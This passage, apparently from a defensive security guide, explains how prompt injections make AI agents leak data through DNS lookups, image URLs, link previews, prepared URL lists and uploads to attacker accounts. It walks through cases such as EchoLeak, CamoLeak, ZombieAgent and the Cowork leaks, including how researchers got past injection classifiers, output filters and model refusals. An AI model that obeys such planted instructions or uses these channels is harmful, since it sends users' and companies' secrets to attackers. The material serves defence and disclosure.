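| No resolver in the container | Cannot leave by DNS | Cannot leave by DNS |
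| Lookups by the proxy, for listed names only | Cannot leave by DNS if the entries are exact and the check comes first | The same |
| DNS firewall that allows only listed names | Cannot leave by DNS if the entries are exact and no other resolver is within reach | The same |
| DNS firewall that blocks known bad domains | Leaves through any domain not yet on the block list | Leaves in about 9,100 lookups |
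| Limit of ten lookups a minute | Leaves in the first lookup | Leaves in about 15 hours |

Removing the resolver is the simplest effective remedy. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's sandbox, where commands can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. A program gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy looks it up if the rules permit. Code that tries to make its own lookup should have nowhere to send it. However, programs that ignore proxy settings or must resolve names themselves stop working. An operator who turns the resolver back on to fix a failing build also reopens the DNS channel.

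Anthropic notes that hooks and local MCP servers run outside this sandbox by default. They still use the developer machine's ordinary resolver, which will look up any name.

A proxy that makes DNS lookups has to compare each requested name with the allowlist first and discard unlisted names without looking them up. Some proxies look up a name to check whether it leads to an internal machine. If a proxy does this before consulting the allowlist, the attacker's server receives the name and the data in it, even though the proxy then refuses the connection. The log would show a blocked request, so an administrator might reasonably think the filter had worked.

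If the list contains only exact host names, code can look up only those names and has nowhere to insert data. A wildcard entry lets code put data in the part of the name that the wildcard covers. Whether an attacker can read that data depends on who runs the name servers. Lookups under a package registry's domain normally go to the registry's own servers, where the attacker can't read them. Some services, however, delegate subdomains to name servers run by their customers, who then receive the lookups under those subdomains. Gebala's rule for amazonaws.com is a broad wildcard. It is probably safe against leaks through lookups because Amazon runs the servers, but it also allows lookups of other customers' storage buckets.

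A DNS firewall, which many organisations already have in some form, suits sandboxes that can't do without a resolver. NIST's *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* (2026) recommends "protective DNS", a resolver that analyses queries and blocks those that match known threats or break the organisation's rules. The guide lists data exfiltration over DNS among the misuses this service should prevent. However, lists of known threats are of limited use here because an attacker can register a new domain for each attack. For factory equipment and other devices with narrow tasks, NIST suggests a highly restricted firewall that permits only the systems a device needs. This stricter design better suits an agent with four permitted hosts, which is more like these devices than like an office laptop.

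The firewall can filter only the queries that pass through it. NIST therefore advises that only resolvers with the right policy settings should be able to communicate with the internet. Without that restriction, code in the sandbox could send its queries to a public resolver. It could also use DNS over HTTPS, a standard that carries lookups inside encrypted web traffic. A filter on ordinary DNS traffic would miss these lookups, so the egress proxy must not allow any host that offers this service. NIST generally recommends encrypting DNS traffic, but notes that encryption can also help attackers.

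Some organisations that use a cloud-based protective DNS service let their machines fall back to ordinary resolution during an outage. NIST recommends a local protective resolver as a backup for such outages. For an agent's sandbox, letting lookups fail is safer, because a delayed build does less harm than an open exfiltration channel.

Restricting lookups costs little. Gebala puts the price of Amazon's basic firewall at $0.60 per million queries. Advanced rules that look for tunnelling cost another $0.16 an hour for each private network, or about $117 a month. These rules get more evidence from a theft that sends 9,100 long names than from one that sends a key in a single lookup.

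Rate limits have the same weakness. The container needs at least a few lookups to remain usable, and one is enough to send out the key. A limit would slow the theft of the file, but an agent that first selects the valuable records can send them out in a few minutes at ten lookups a minute. If the limit applies to each session separately, a thief who can start several sessions can also divide the file among them. A rate limit is worth adding where a wildcard entry has to stay, because it gives someone more time to notice the traffic.

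The example company already sends its web traffic through a proxy, so it can remove the resolver from the container and have the proxy look up the four permitted hosts by their exact names. If the company moves the bug-report MCP server into the container, that server can't make its own lookups either. Restricting lookups on the build server would achieve little until connections there have an allowlist too. The developer's browser also makes its own lookups, including one for any new host in an image address in the agent's answer.

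## Restricting images and links that the chat window loads

The example company's proxy and DNS rules don't cover the developer's browser. Depending on how the chat page handles images, the browser can send out the key when it loads an image in the agent's answer.

### How an image sends data out

Markdown represents a remote picture only by its address, as does HTML, the language of web pages, so the browser has to request the picture from the host in that address. A theft takes four steps:

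1. The planted text leads the model to collect private data and write an image whose address points to the attacker's server and includes the data.
2. The chat page converts the image's Markdown into HTML.
3. The browser requests the picture.
4. The attacker's server logs the requested address.

An image URL can leak data without a click because browsers load images when they display a page. The leak works even if the attacker's server returns an error instead of a picture. The user then sees a broken image, which few people would recognize as a sign of data theft. An ordinary link can carry the same data but leaks it only if the user clicks.

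This method works much better for the key than for the customer file. If the attacker's server accepts addresses with room for 7,800 characters of data, each address can carry 3,900 bytes in hexadecimal, so the 1,000,000-byte file would need 257 images. The model would also have to write two million characters of data into its answers, which the developer would probably notice. An attacker can avoid this problem if the agent can create a download link for the file, because the image address then only has to carry the short link.

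Researchers demonstrated image leaks in 2023 against ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard. According to Chi, in *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, Willison has described the technique since at least that year, and it still works in 2026. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported such a leak to Microsoft, the company blocked it with what it calls a deterministic defence. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that such a defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model writes. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier that looks for injections, only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

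A chat page can set a deterministic rule for which images load through its Content Security Policy (CSP), which the web server sends to the browser with the page. The browser checks each image's address against the policy's img-src list and sends no request if the host isn't listed. CSP is therefore a domain allowlist for the browser, and like the container's allowlist, it doesn't examine the data in an address. It also doesn't stop the browser from opening a link that the user clicks.

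### Permitted hosts that fetch other addresses

Some web services have a server-side fetch endpoint, which retrieves any address a visitor submits. Messaging services use one to preview links, and image search engines use one to analyse pictures. If a chat page's CSP permits the service's host, an image URL can point to the endpoint and include the attacker's address as a parameter. The browser contacts only the permitted host, but the host's server then contacts the attacker, and CSP does not control that second request.

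In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security used such an endpoint to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and Teams chats. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which began with an email that the employee didn't have to open. When she later asked Copilot a question, it searched her mailbox for relevant material and could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many workplace topics.

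The attack had to pass three checks, including a Microsoft classifier that screened incoming text for prompt injections and a filter that removed external links and images from Copilot's answers. The email got past the classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. The filter recognised only the most common Markdown notation, so the researchers had Copilot use another.

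The last check was the chat page's CSP. Its image list had 29 different entries, including 11 wildcards that allowed every subdomain. The researchers searched the permitted hosts for one that would contact their server. An endpoint in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, did so only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site, but one in Teams worked without an invitation. Copilot wrote an image that pointed to the Teams endpoint, the employee's browser requested it, and Microsoft's server passed the data to the researchers' server.

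Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the conversation so far and any emails, files and chats it had retrieved. Ravia believes administrators had no setting that could have prevented a leak.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which he considered very long for a flaw of this kind. He said Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft said that it had fixed the problem before any customer was affected.

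*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May. It reports that Microsoft began removing links in the overlooked notation, along with embedded images, from incoming external text. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some cases. Both changes make the injection harder, but neither would stop the Teams endpoint from fetching an attacker's address. The paper relies on public documents, so Microsoft may have made changes that the paper doesn't describe.

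An attack described a year later used another Microsoft service in the same way. Varonis, a data-security company, found a flaw in the search page of Copilot's enterprise version and named it SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search query. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so one click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and write an image whose address included the title of an email.

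Microsoft's safeguard against dangerous HTML in Copilot's answers wrapped each answer so that the browser displayed any HTML as plain text, but only after the answer was complete. Like most chat pages, Copilot's displayed the answer as the model generated it. Until the safeguard ran, the browser treated the HTML as part of the page, so it had already requested the picture.

The CSP permitted every subdomain of bing.com. When Bing's image search is given the address of a picture, Bing's own servers fetch the picture, and that request delivered the email's subject line to the attacker. A subject line can be enough to break into an account, since many services put a login code there. Varonis warns that an attacker could also have obtained meeting details and any SharePoint or OneDrive file the victim could open.

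In its 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw critical, reported that it had fully mitigated it and recorded no exploitation. The numerical scores were less severe, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

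Microsoft's advisory classifies the flaw as command injection and doesn't mention Bing. Varonis argues that its attack needed all three weaknesses: the query instructions that Copilot followed, the late safeguard and the Bing endpoint. Fixing any one of them would therefore have stopped this attack, but if Microsoft left the Bing endpoint in place, a later attacker could still use it with a different injection.

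Microsoft could have found the Bing problem earlier. The list that Ravia published in 2025 already included the wildcard for bing.com, and image search normally fetches pictures from addresses that users supply. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it also looks for variants of the flaws reported to it. Either it missed Bing or it decided to leave the entry in place.

### A permitted domain that had expired

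A host can also become unsafe when its owner changes. Noma Security, an AI security company, found an example in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites, where potential customers, or "leads", enter their contact details. An attacker could enter instructions instead. When an employee asked the agent about that lead, the agent collected other leads' email addresses and added them to an image URL (Willison, 2025).

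Salesforce's CSP failed to block the image because it permitted every subdomain of a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain, for $5 according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. Browsers then allowed images from the researchers' server, so the attack didn't need a fetch endpoint.

Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and rated it 9.4 out of 10 (Çelebi, 2025). An attacker could have used it to take data from a company's customer database, but the only known use is Noma's own demonstration. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain (The Hacker News, 2025).

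The new list limits where an agent's output can go even if the CSP is too permissive. But it would fail in the same way if a trusted domain expired and someone else registered it. It also doesn't prevent the agent from obeying text in a form. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security later found new ways to extract company data through public forms in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches.

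### Messages that open in another app

The CSP on an agent vendor's chat page can't prevent leaks through link previews when a developer talks to the agent through a messaging app, because she doesn't load that page. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that the app requests a linked page without waiting for a click, to show a title, a description and a thumbnail.

The request to the attacker's site often comes from the messaging company's servers, in which case it never crosses the developer's own network and her employer's firewall can't block or log it. PromptArmor set up a public site where people could test their own combinations of agent and app, and the site recorded visits from Slack's and Telegram's preview programs. One log that PromptArmor published contains a name and an API key.

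OpenClaw, an agent that people often use through messaging apps, was vulnerable with its default Telegram settings. PromptArmor reports that turning off link previews in OpenClaw's configuration file stops data from reaching the test site. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let users disable previews for individual chats or channels, so that users can keep previews in conversations with people. PromptArmor describes no thefts by real attackers.

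Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's Microsoft 365 files and messages, had a similar problem with images. In a blog entry of 26 May, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) traces the problem to messages that the agent sends to its own user. Microsoft promises in its documentation that Cowork will ask for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Cowork didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and users had no setting to change this.

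Messages to oneself could leak data through external images, though they seem harmless because the recipient already has access to the data. When the user opened such a message, Teams or Outlook requested the images, and the image addresses carried data to the attacker.

The data consisted of download links. Cowork can obtain links that let anyone who has them download SharePoint and OneDrive files without logging in. Leaking a link instead of the file itself avoids the size limit that protects large files from ordinary image leaks. If the example company's agent could create such a link for the customer file, one image containing the link would let an attacker download all 1,000,000 bytes.

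In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploaded a skill (a file of reusable instructions for the agent) in which five of the 81 lines were malicious. He then asked Cowork to review his week's work. Cowork collected links to files with financial and personal data and sent them to him in a Teams message. The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Cowork chose between automatically, which leaked more documents. Five trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that data could leak this way.

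The user had little chance to notice the theft because Cowork's activity display showed that it had sent a Teams message but did not show the malicious content. If he had scheduled the weekly review to run automatically, the theft could have recurred without him asking for anything.

PromptArmor published its findings to warn users about what it considered a risk in the product's design. At the time, it reported no fix and no real-world thefts. It advises administrators to reduce the number of files that each user, and therefore the agent, can read. Administrators can also block downloads from selected SharePoint sites, which prevents the agent from obtaining the links. A major drawback is that users can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them, sync them, or open them in Word or Excel. It would be better for Microsoft to require approval for every message that contains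 an external image, or to stop loading external images in messages that an agent wrote.

### Comparing the remedies

The table lists what each remedy would have stopped and what users would lose.

| Remedy | Leaks it would have stopped | What remains open | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render no remote images | EchoLeak's no-click version, SearchLeak, ForcedLeak | Links that users click; other apps | No charts or photos from outside sites |
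| List exact hosts and paths in the CSP | EchoLeak's no-click version, SearchLeak | A listed domain that changes hands; links that users click | Pictures disappear when a service moves them |
| Remove fetch endpoints from permitted hosts | EchoLeak's no-click version, SearchLeak | Any permitted host the attacker owns | Loss of previews or image search, unless the service moves them to another host |
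| Audit domain ownership | ForcedLeak | Fetch endpoints; domains that expire between audits | Almost none |
| Remove remote images before display | EchoLeak's no-click version, SearchLeak, ForcedLeak | Any notation the sanitiser misses | As for rendering no remote images, and answers may appear more slowly |
| Disable link previews | The messaging-app leak | Links that users click | No titles or thumbnails |

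Google chose the first remedy for Gemini. Checkmarx, a software-security company, quotes Google's explanation that Gemini's sanitiser identifies external image addresses and doesn't render them, so the no-click version of EchoLeak can't work there. Microsoft didn't commit to fixing a similar leak that Checkmarx demonstrated in Copilot Chat, because it didn't consider the leak a vulnerability. A vendor that adopts Google's rule can still display images that the user uploads or the model generates, as long as the page loads them from the vendor's own storage.

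Some products need to load outside images, such as a shop's agent that may have to show goods from several suppliers. Their vendors can write narrower CSP entries. An entry can include a path, so Microsoft could have replaced the Teams wildcard with the exact location of the icons its page needed. The browser would then have blocked requests to the preview endpoint.

Restricting addresses by path has two limitations. The browser ignores everything after the question mark when it compares paths, so a listed address can still carry data there. If a permitted address redirects the browser, the browser checks the new host against the list but not the new path, so whoever writes the list should also test the permitted addresses for redirects.

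Reddy and Gujral recommend a policy that blocks everything by default and permits only the application's own hosts, listed without wildcards. Images from other hosts would go through a media proxy, a server that fetches them for the page. The proxy would accept only unexpired addresses with a valid signature. Reddy and Gujral expect both measures to block image leaks like EchoLeak's, but they ran no experiments.

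For the signature to make the media proxy safe, the application should sign only addresses from a trusted source, such as the shop's product database. If it signs every image address the model writes, the proxy becomes a server-side fetch endpoint, just like a proxy that fetches any address. Even valid signatures may not be enough. In the CamoLeak attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, the attacker prepared a list of signed addresses in advance.

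A company that lists someone else's host in its CSP can delete or narrow the entry, but only the host's owner can remove an endpoint that fetches user-supplied URLs. Microsoft ran the chat page, Teams and Bing, so it could have changed either the page's CSP or the endpoints. Varonis advises security teams to review their CSP lists for any domain with such an endpoint. Reviewers have to know what each service does, because they can't tell from the host name.

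Auditing domain ownership is easier. Someone records who registered each allowlisted domain and when the registration expires, and deletes entries the page no longer uses. Companies should also keep their retired domains registered until they have removed them from every allowlist. These steps wouldn't help with a service such as Google Forms, where the domain's owner stays the same but an attacker can collect other people's data in his own account.

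The failures in EchoLeak and SearchLeak suggest how to build the sanitiser. Microsoft's filter missed one way of writing an image in Markdown, but the different notations all produce the same image element once the page has converted them to HTML. Filtering after that conversion, and keeping only a short list of permitted elements, is safer. The sanitiser must also finish processing each piece of the answer before the browser receives it. If it waits for the whole answer, users no longer see text appear as the model writes. To avoid this, it has to work piece by piece and hold back any element that is still incomplete.

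None of these remedies makes it safe to click a link. Microsoft's filter was supposed to remove external links from Copilot's answers, but removing them also deprives users of legitimate sources. A less restrictive option is to show the full address and ask the user to confirm before opening it. This relies on the user noticing a key or an encoded file name in a long address, and people approve most confirmation prompts.

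The example company doesn't run the chat page, so it can't change the page's CSP. Its administrators can read which image hosts the CSP allows, since their browsers receive it, and ask the vendor about any host that looks unnecessary. They can also use a managed browser, such as Chrome with company policies, to block all images on the chat site. The developers would lose little, because a coding agent's answers are mostly text and code. Developers who also use the agent through Slack or Telegram would need to turn off link previews there.

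## Restricting which full web addresses an agent may open

Some vendors apply a URL provenance check, which is stricter than a list of allowed hosts, to the tools that open web pages. The agent may open an address only if the full address is already known from a source the agent didn't write. Suppose the example company turns page fetching back on so its agent can read documentation, and a planted bug report leads the agent to request an address that ends in the 40-character key. Nobody could have published that address without knowing the key, so the tool blocks the request regardless of the host.

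The rule covers only the page-fetching tool, so commands in the company's container can still compose any address on the four permitted hosts.

### How ChatGPT's rule developed

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends up to half an hour reading web pages, along with any email account or file store the user has connected, and then writes a report. *ShadowLeak*, by the network-security company Radware, describes how a single email could make it leak data from the user's mailbox. The email, which posed as a message about a company restructuring, led the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox, add them to a web address on the attacker's server and open the resulting web address. The attack required nothing from the victim except a request for research on her emails.

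The researchers' first attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. In later attempts it sometimes opened the address but left out the personal data. They solved this by having the agent encode the data first, which the email presented as a security measure. The final version worked in every test, although Radware doesn't say how many it ran.

OpenAI's servers sent the requests, so the victim's employer could not see or block them. ChatGPT already had a check called url_safe, which limited the images and links in its answers. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent opened itself. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after the report, and Radware (2025) announced the flaw on 18 September.

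OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, the model could no longer add a name or other user data to a base address. But it could still open an address in an attacker's email, as long as it left the address unchanged.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that used this gap. The attacker's email contained a list of 37 complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen data, and the attacker's server logged the visits. This followed OpenAI's rule because ChatGPT hadn't composed any of the addresses. The researchers also prepared longer lists, with a separate address for each character in each position, to keep the characters in order.

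The theft could also continue after the first conversation. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory feature after reading a connected service in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and then read a connected service. A malicious file could therefore save an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to read the attacker's email whenever the user sent a message. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced them on 8 January.

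OpenAI had years to prepare for this technique. In 2023, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, described using a separate address for each letter. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* later described it as a way around an earlier version of ChatGPT's address check.

After OpenAI's ZombieAgent fix, ChatGPT could open a link from an email only if the link was in a public index or the user had supplied it. OpenAI explained the design on 28 January 2026. Its crawler records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An agent may open an address automatically if exactly that address is in the crawler's index. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the address may contain information from the conversation.

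OpenAI says it does not rely on a list of trusted sites because such a list would produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them, and because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an untrusted one. Redirects are less dangerous when the rule covers the whole address. The first site then receives only an address that was already public, so the only user data it can pass on is the fact that the agent chose that address.

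OpenAI claims that this design guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the URL itself, not that a page is trustworthy or free of hostile instructions. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that an attacker can get around this guarantee by using pages that are already in the index. Rehberger points out that a larger blog probably has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands.

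### How much a choice of address reveals

If an agent may open any one of N addresses, whoever sees which one it opened can learn up to log₂ N bits, because k bits distinguish between 2ᵏ equally likely possibilities. A series of r requests can therefore carry up to r × log₂ N bits.

Each request to one of ZombieAgent's 37 addresses can carry up to log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. Sending the company's key one character at a time takes 40 requests. Each hexadecimal character has only 16 possible values, or four bits, so an ideal encoding could send the key's 160 bits in 31 requests. The customer file contains 8,000,000 bits and would need about 1.5 million requests (8,000,000 ÷ 5.2). The table gives the minimum number of requests for address lists of different lengths.

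| Addresses the agent may open | Bits per request | Requests for the key | Requests for the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 160 | 8,000,000 |
| 37 | 5.2 | 31 | About 1.5 million |
| 1,024 | 10 | 16 | 800,000 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 10 | 500,000 |

At one request a second, sending the file would take about 18 days with 37 addresses, compared with two and a half hours by DNS. The provenance check protects large files fairly well, but is much less effective for the key or a few selected customer records. A single request is enough to leak some secrets. If an attacker wants to know whether a certain company is in the customer file, the agent can answer by opening one of two pages.

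Doubling the list of allowed addresses lets the agent leak only one more bit per request, so shortening the list doesn't help much. Cutting it from 1,024 addresses to 37 only about halves the rate of the leak. Limiting the number of requests reduces the leak in direct proportion, and an attacker who can't see any of the requests learns nothing from them.

### Signed image addresses in GitHub Copilot Chat

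An attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code, applied the same principle to images. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how the attacker hid instructions in an invisible comment on a pull request, a proposed change to a repository. When another user asked about the pull request, Copilot read the comment. Copilot had that user's permissions, so it could also read her private repositories.

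GitHub's Content Security Policy blocked images from outside hosts. To show outside images in documents, GitHub runs a proxy called Camo, which fetches an image only if its address carries GitHub's cryptographic signature. Copilot couldn't sign an address it had just composed. But GitHub signs the outside image addresses in any document a user submits, even if that user is an attacker. Legit Security's researcher obtained a signed address for every character he needed and put the list in the hidden comment.

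Copilot then wrote the stolen text as a row of images. The user's browser requested them from Camo, which fetched each one from the researcher's server. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing unusual. The researcher used this method to extract the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. He also had Copilot search a user's code for an Amazon access key and send out the result.

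Caching might have hidden repeated characters, because a proxy or browser that already has an image doesn't need to fetch it again. The researcher avoided this by having Copilot add a changing number to each signed address. Camo evidently accepted the altered addresses, so the signature didn't protect the whole address. Requiring an exact match would have blocked the altered addresses, but not the original ones on the prepared list.

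Legit Security rated the CamoLeak flaw 9.6 out of 10. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed it by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies CamoLeak as an incident in which an AI system caused harm, but Legit Security describes only its own demonstrations.

### Deciding which addresses count as known

Anthropic's rule for Claude's page-fetching tool originally allowed addresses from more sources than OpenAI's index did. The tool could open addresses that the user had provided or that had appeared in earlier search results or fetched pages. In the tool's manual, Anthropic warned of a "residual risk".

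In July, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a way to extract personal data using the links in fetched pages. Paul built a website that claimed Claude had to identify its user by working through a directory of profiles letter by letter. Each page linked to pages for the next letter, and those links became "known" when Claude fetched the page. Claude followed them until it had spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it would have found nothing suspicious.

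Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. It has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. This removes the easiest source of prepared addresses, but it also stops the agent from reading a website in a normal way, by following links from one page to the next. The tool can still open addresses from search results, so an attacker with enough pages in those results could presumably offer Claude a choice of addresses, but with less control over which ones appeared.

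Addresses "from the user" can also be unsafe. In his notes on the tool's launch in 2025, Willison pointed out that applications built on Anthropic's API often copy untrusted text into the user's message. If the example company's program pasted a bug report into that message, every address in the report would count as provided by the user. The tool's original rules also accepted addresses returned by the application's own tools. A developer whose program adds other text to the user's message should first record where each address came from, and accept only those the user typed.

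Exempting whole domains also weakens the rule, because it then works as an ordinary domain allowlist for those domains. Tenable, another security company, found that ChatGPT's earlier url_safe check always accepted addresses on bing.com, and Imperva found that it accepted any path or parameter on openai.com.

### Checking every request

A provenance check also has to run each time the agent opens an address. Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot, which had a different safeguard that could remove sensitive data from an address before Copilot opened it. Like SearchLeak, the attack began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link that contained instructions.

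The researchers tested the safeguard with a harmless secret phrase. Copilot removed the phrase from its first request but included it when repeating the request. The safeguard covered only the first attempt, which Varonis suspects was a decision to save time, so an attacker only had to make Copilot do everything twice. The attacker's server could then send Copilot further questions, such as where the user lived or what she had last discussed with Copilot, and the exchange continued even after she closed the tab.

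Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The flaw didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. Varonis advises vendors to make sure safeguards still apply to repeated actions and follow-up requests. The simplest way to do this is to put the check in the component that sends the request, so every retry has to pass it too.

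Every app needs the check as well. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI at first left url_safe out of ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps, and warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about or use the newer check.

### Limiting what the remaining choices reveal

An independent index stops an attacker from supplying a new list of web addresses in an email, as happened in ZombieAgent. The attacker first has to publish the pages and wait for the crawler to find them, which takes time but little money. The index is therefore most useful when combined with a limit on what the attacker can learn from the agent's choice of pages.

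A cap on the number of requests is one such limit. An early version of ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited the attack in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) to ten characters per prompt. At that rate, stealing the company's key would take four prompts, though an attacker with 65,536 indexed pages could in theory do it in one. Anthropic lets developers set their own cap. Five requests with ZombieAgent's list would carry only 26 bits, far too few for the key, but the cap has to count requests across prompts, because otherwise a standing instruction like the one in ZombieAgent can collect the rest later.

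Rehberger proposes barring an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or serving it a cached copy the second time. This makes a short list of addresses much less useful to an attacker, because most secrets contain repeated characters. With 37 addresses, each opened at most once, the order of all 37 visits could carry only about 143 of the key's 160 bits. If the requests arrived out of order, the attacker would learn at most which pages the agent had opened, or 37 bits.

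But ZombieAgent's longer lists already avoid repetition. An attacker who prepares 16 addresses for each of the key's 40 positions needs 640 pages, and the agent opens each of them at most once. The order in which the requests arrive doesn't matter either, because each address includes its position. Paul's nested links also avoided repetition, since every step led to a new page.

A much stronger limit is to serve every page from a copy that the vendor stored before the conversation began, as Codex's web search does by default. The attacker's server then receives no request, so the attacker can't tell which page the agent read. But stored pages go out of date. In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a user describes how Claude repeatedly gave him outdated limits from Slack's documentation, most likely because its tool had cached an old copy.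 This is an inconvenience for a coding agent that reads manuals, but an agent that checks prices or news would often be wrong.

When an agent needs live pages, a domain list can complement the provenance check. The example company could permit only the official documentation sites for the software it uses. An attacker who can't see those sites' traffic learns nothing from the agent's choice of page. Willison recommends the domain setting in Anthropic's tool as much stronger than the rule on composed addresses, but warns that domains that can't leak data are hard to find.

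Asking the user to confirm an unknown address works best against the attack that the provenance check already handles. A user may notice her own name in a long address, but an address from a prepared list ends in a single letter and looks harmless. Forty warnings in a row would probably alarm her, but an attacker could use fewer requests or spread them over several days. The Hacker News also describes Lies-in-the-Loop, an attack that exploits users' trust in confirmation prompts and affected Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

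During a scheduled task, there may be no user present to confirm an unknown address, so the tool should refuse to open it instead of waiting for an answer.

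## Allowed services where an attacker can hold an account

Commands in the example company's container can still send anything they like to the four permitted hosts. All four are multi-tenant, meaning that unrelated customers, an attacker included, can hold accounts there and store data. Services identify the customer who receives the data in different parts of a request:

- An API usually relies on the credential.
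- An online form has its own path, and the owner of the form receives whatever visitors submit.
- Cloud storage often gives each customer a separate host name under a shared domain.

A domain allowlist can tell customers apart only if the service puts them in the host name and the entries are exact.

### Uploads to a stranger's Anthropic account

Johann Rehberger's October 2025 attack used Anthropic's Files API to copy a Claude user's data into another Anthropic account. The Files API stores an uploaded file in the account that owns the API key sent with it. The filter on Claude's code sandbox checked only the host name, so it allowed uploads that used another customer's key.

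In the demonstration on Embrace The Red, a user asks Claude to analyse a document that the attacker wrote. Instructions in the document make Claude retrieve the user's last conversation, save it as a file in the sandbox and upload it with the attacker's key. The attacker then finds the file in his account. Rehberger says that each file can be up to 30 MB and that nothing prevents sending several. The example company's customer file is a thirtieth of that size, so a single request could carry it, whereas DNS would take about 9,100 lookups.

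The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused the instructions for some time, objecting especially to an API key in plain view. Rehberger got past the refusals by making the planted text look more ordinary. The filter would have permitted the upload whatever the wording.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope because it concerned model safety. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that the default network setting was a security vulnerability because an adversary could exploit it. On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error. SecurityWeek asked Anthropic whether it planned a fix, but its article, *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, reports no answer. Rehberger had suggested fixing the problem by allowing the sandbox to communicate only with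 the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, in January 2026 with the same weakness. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated it. A user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a Word file disguised as a skill. Text in the file, hidden by its formatting, led Cowork to upload the largest document to the attacker's account without asking for approval. That document contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

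PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* calls Anthropic's weakest model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, uploaded customer records after a user gave it a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor doesn't report a success rate for either model, so the tests don't show how much harder Opus was to fool. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives some idea of how well a better model can resist prompt injection. In a benchmark, attacks on the later Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when the attacker could adapt the attack 100 times.

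Anthropic had warned users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor noted that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops. It agreed with Willison that it is unfair to expect ordinary users to recognise the signs of a prompt injection.

### Which products Anthropic has fixed

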